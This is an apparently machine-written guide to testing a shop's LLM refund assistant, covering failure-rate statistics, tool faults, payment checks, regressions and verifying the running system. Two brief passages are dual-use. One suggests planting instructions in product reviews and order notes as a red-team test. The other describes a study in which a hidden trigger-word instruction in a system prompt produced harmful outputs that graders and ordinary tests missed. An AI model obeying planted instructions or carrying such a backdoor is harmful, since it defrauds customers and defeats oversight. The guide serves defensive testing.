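where p is the chance of a correct answer, θ measures how favourable the wording is, and β measures how difficult the item is. Suppose the shop has 200 requests and 100 styles of message, which makes 20,000 combinations. It could run 400 of these, so that each style appears with four requests and each request in two styles. PromptEval would fit θ and β to the 400 results and predict the other 19,600.

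On MMLU, a budget equal to two ordinary evaluations was enough to accurately estimate how scores varied across 100 templates. The shop has only four results per style, so its estimates could be much rougher. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that developers of consumer products look at the 5% quantile, the score that about 95% of wordings reach or exceed, because most customers don't know how to write a good prompt.

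PromptEval's formula assumes that an awkward wording makes every request harder by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The reversals that Hua and colleagues found on individual questions suggest this is often untrue. PromptEval is therefore better at finding styles of message that cause errors than at finding individual requests that fail because of a typo.

### How much a clean record proves

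If an assistant's true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent requests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The shop therefore needs 300 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A trial of 25 requests without a failure may be enough to choose between two models, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 12%.

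A good assistant can fail this test by chance. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 requests without a failure. The shop could instead decide in advance to test 473 requests and allow one failure, which gives the same assurance about the 1% limit. An assistant that fails on 0.1% of requests would pass this longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one.

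Repeating a few requests many times does not replace testing many different ones. Suppose one request in 20 always fails. If the shop picks ten requests at random and runs each 30 times, it has a 60% chance of picking ten that work and seeing 300 clean runs. With 300 different requests, it would almost certainly see a failure. The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the mix of requests in the test. If 60 of the 300 are disputes over several orders, a clean result puts the failure rate on disputes below 5%, not 1%.

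Running the same request several times helps the shop find requests that fail only some of the time. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) explains that a single run is least informative when an agent succeeds about half the time. A request with that success rate has only a 3% chance of passing five runs in a row. A request that fails a tenth of the time has a 59% chance, so the shop may need more repeats for its most expensive refunds. The shop can use its results to calculate a rough pass^k for the requests it repeated. Researchers at Princeton University also used five runs per task in their reliability study.

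### Bad documents, broken tools and attackers

The shop can measure the effect of a bad document by running a request with its normal search results, then again with one document added. The five additions in the plan might be the old returns policy without its date, a policy on gift cards, a duplicate passage, a long order history and another country's rules. The shop should vary where they appear in the results, because misleading passages can do more harm when they come first.

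To test the tools, the shop could make a lookup fail, rearrange the fields in an order record, or cut the connection just after a payment goes through. The Princeton researchers found that agents often coped with technical faults but failed after trivial changes in the wording of a request. This supports the plan's choice to spend more runs on wording. But the lost connection still needs its own test because it could cause a double refund.

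The 3/n rule doesn't cover attackers, because they don't send typical messages. If an attack works one time in 100, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers should act like attackers by planting instructions in product reviews and order notes, and changing the instructions after each failure. They should also attack the payment code directly to check that it refuses any refund larger than the original payment, regardless of the model's output.

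Singapore AISI recommends that teams list the failures they will not accept, however rare, then fix and retest each one they find. Sending a refund to a stranger's account would belong on the shop's list even if the assistant had handled 300 ordinary requests without error.

### Checking the payment and the procedure

The Princeton researchers examined transcripts from the customer-service test τ-bench and found that incorrect charges or refunds were the most common violation across all the models. After every run, a program should therefore read the shop's test records and check that the right customer received the right amount once and that nothing else changed. A second check should compare the assistant's reply with those records. Before trusting either check, the shop should run an assistant that does nothing and confirm that this assistant fails on valid requests.

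The assistant can also make a correct payment while breaking a rule. Suppose it refunds $120 that a customer is owed without getting the required approval. The payment record looks right, but the next refund of that size might go to someone who isn't owed it. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks its actions against them. The shop could write its few most important rules in ordinary code and use a tool like this for the rest.

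Such checks can be too strict. An agent may reach the right result by a route the test's author didn't expect, and Singapore AISI advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls unless the workflow is fixed in advance. The shop has good reason to require approval before a large payment, but little reason to care whether the assistant reads the policy or the order first.

### Trials with customers

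NIST (2025) defines field testing as evaluating what happens when people use an application in realistic settings. The shop could first run the assistant alongside its staff, without letting the assistant pay refunds, and compare the refunds it proposes with the staff's decisions. Staff could then approve or reject each proposal, and later the assistant could handle a small share of customers alone, with a low limit on each payment. Simulated customers can reveal obvious faults before the trial, but they tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

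Payment records don't show what customers understood. After each conversation, the shop could ask the customer how much money they expect and when, then compare the answer with the record. If 60 customers all answer correctly, the true rate of misunderstanding is probably below 5%.

The required test result also depends on who makes the final decision. The Princeton researchers note that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone. At the approval stage, the shop should therefore also measure how many wrong refunds its staff let through.

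### Finding the part at fault

When a test fails, the shop can find the part to repair by replacing one part's output at a time with a correct result. If the assistant paid $80 for one kettle, a tester can put the right policy into the prompt by hand. If the amount is then correct on repeated runs, the search probably caused the error. If not, the tester can check whether the order record was wrong, the model misread it, or the parser picked out the wrong number.

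Testing the parts separately makes this search quicker. The shop needs to test the search component with a list of questions and the passages it should return for them, the parser with examples of malformed output, and the payment system with repeated requests. These tests run quickly, and most don't need a language model, so the shop can repeat them after every code change.

Good results for each part of an application do not certify the whole application. Suppose the search finds the right policy 98% of the time, the model chooses the right refund 97% of the time when it has that policy, and the parser reads 99% of requests correctly. Multiplying these rates gives 94%, but the model may do worse on the unclear messages that the search handles, and the parser may accept a well-formed request for the wrong amount. Reynolds's audit checks for this kind of gap between separate findings, and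 a test of the whole assistant can measure its effect directly.

### Repeating the tests after a change

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's behaviour had changed substantially within months. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes how a new model version or setting can break previously stable behaviour. This is a silent regression if nothing visibly fails. For example, the assistant might still reply politely and produce valid refund requests, but start including the delivery charge in the amount.

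The shop's own edits can have the same effect. The shop should run at least part of the test plan again whenever it adds a sentence to the system prompt, revises the returns policy or adds a tool. If the provider offers a fixed version of the model, the shop can use it and choose when to move to the next.

Keeping the result for each request makes a regression easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails on 9 of 300 requests and the new one fails on 17. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, the difference between their scores (97.0% and 94.3%) could easily be due to chance. But the per-request results might show that the new version broke nine requests that used to work and fixed only one. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur only about 2% of the time.

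*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three NIST workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners said they struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and one said it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found something unusual. The shop can plan for this by keeping the previous version ready and deciding in advance which failures will make it switch back.

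### Checking which system is running

The shop can repeat its tests after a change only if it knows about the change. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a grader could detect a change from a system's outputs. They divided each system into six parts: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the retrieval settings and documents, the supporting software, and the code that processes the output. They compared the original system with six altered versions, each of which differed from it in one part. They gave 120 invented tasks to the original and to each altered version in nine rounds, with different models and random seeds, for a total of 7,560 results.

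| Grader | Outputs accepted, original system | Outputs accepted, altered systems | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% | 10.6 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% | 5.6 points |

Su and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that stronger graders miss more alterations. Both language models also accepted more outputs from the original system than the fixed rules did, and Qwen3-8B separated original from altered systems slightly better than the rules. Three graders, one of them a small commercial model, are too few to establish a general pattern.

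The results show that a good score is weak evidence of which system produced the answers. When the researchers asked GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the original system's outputs and 52.6% of those from systems with an altered prompt. Substituting another model can even raise the score. In one pair, the declared model scored 92.8% and its replacement scored 100%.

The researchers also hid an instruction in the system prompt that took effect only when a certain word appeared in the user's message. On the ordinary tests, which never included that word, the altered system based on Qwen2.5-7B made exactly the same decisions as the original. On 58 prompts with the word, 81% of its outputs were harmful. The figure was 48% for a Llama model and 100% for a larger Qwen model.

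More tests of the same kind would not have solved this problem. With N random test inputs, the chance of flagging the altered system can exceed the chance of flagging the original by at most Nε, where ε is the average difference between their output distributions. If the two systems differ on only one message in 10,000, 300 tests are at most three percentage points more likely to flag the altered system than the original. If the systems never differ on the kind of message being tested, ε is zero and no number of such tests can distinguish them.

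Comparing the parts themselves is much easier. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. In their main experiment, Su and colleagues detected every alteration by comparing the hashes of the declared parts with those of the running parts. The table adapts their list to the refund assistant.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
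| Model | Exact version, sampling settings, and a hash of the template that formats conversations |
| Prompt | Hash of the complete system prompt |
| Tools | Hash of the tool descriptions and of the code that chooses between them |
| Retrieval | Search settings and an identifier for a saved copy of the policy documents |
| Supporting software | Version of each library and an identifier for the packaged program |
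| Output processing | Hash of the parser |

The researchers' list doesn't include the sampling settings, but their results show why the shop should add them. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed a third of one system's outputs, but the hashes still matched because the list didn't cover temperature. For the same reason, neither the hashes nor the ordinary tests detected a malicious instruction in the conversation template. A mismatched hash is a reason to inspect the part and rerun the tests, but it doesn't prove there is a fault, because harmless edits also change the hash.

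Su and colleagues ran open models on their own machines. A team that uses a model through a provider's interface cannot inspect the model's files and has to rely on the version name the provider reports. The team should therefore also run a small set of test requests on a schedule, even when its own records show no change.

### Costs and objections

The automated part of the plan takes 1,460 runs. At ten cents each, they cost $146, which most shops could afford to repeat for every new model. People's time costs more. Deciding the correct outcome for 300 requests takes 25 hours at five minutes each, but the shop has to repeat this work only when its policies change. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that evaluators should control for cost because an agent can cost much more than a single model call. A useful measure for the shop is the cost per correct refund.

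A smaller shop that is short of resources can start with a small, focused sample. Singapore AISI recommends this because it can reveal problems before the team pays for a larger test. If 30 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, which may be acceptable if a staff member approves every refund.

Local tests are small, so their scores are noisy. If two models score 96% and 94% on the shop's 300 requests, the shop has little evidence that the first is better and might reasonably choose the cheaper one. A public benchmark with thousands of items gives a more precise score, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles the shop's refunds.

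Local results are also hard to compare with anyone else's, which Singapore AISI lists as an unsolved problem. The shop can still compare the assistant with its previous version and with staff by giving them all the same requests. If staff pay the wrong amount on 2% of requests, an assistant that fails on 1% would be an improvement, provided its mistakes are no more expensive.

A team can overfit its own tests just as developers overfit public benchmarks. Suppose it tries 20 versions of a prompt on 50 requests, and every version has a true success rate of 90%. If the results vary independently, the best version will score about 97% on average by luck alone. The team should choose the prompt on one set of requests and measure the failure rate on a second set that it has not used for any decision. Once it starts to fix failures from the second set, it needs new requests for the next measurement,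 and it can take them from those the shop's customers send every day.

The team can also check the tests by breaking the assistant on purpose. The team might delete the $100 approval rule from the system prompt, or change "refund the damaged item" to "refund the order", and run the tests again. If the assistant still passes, the team needs another test case.
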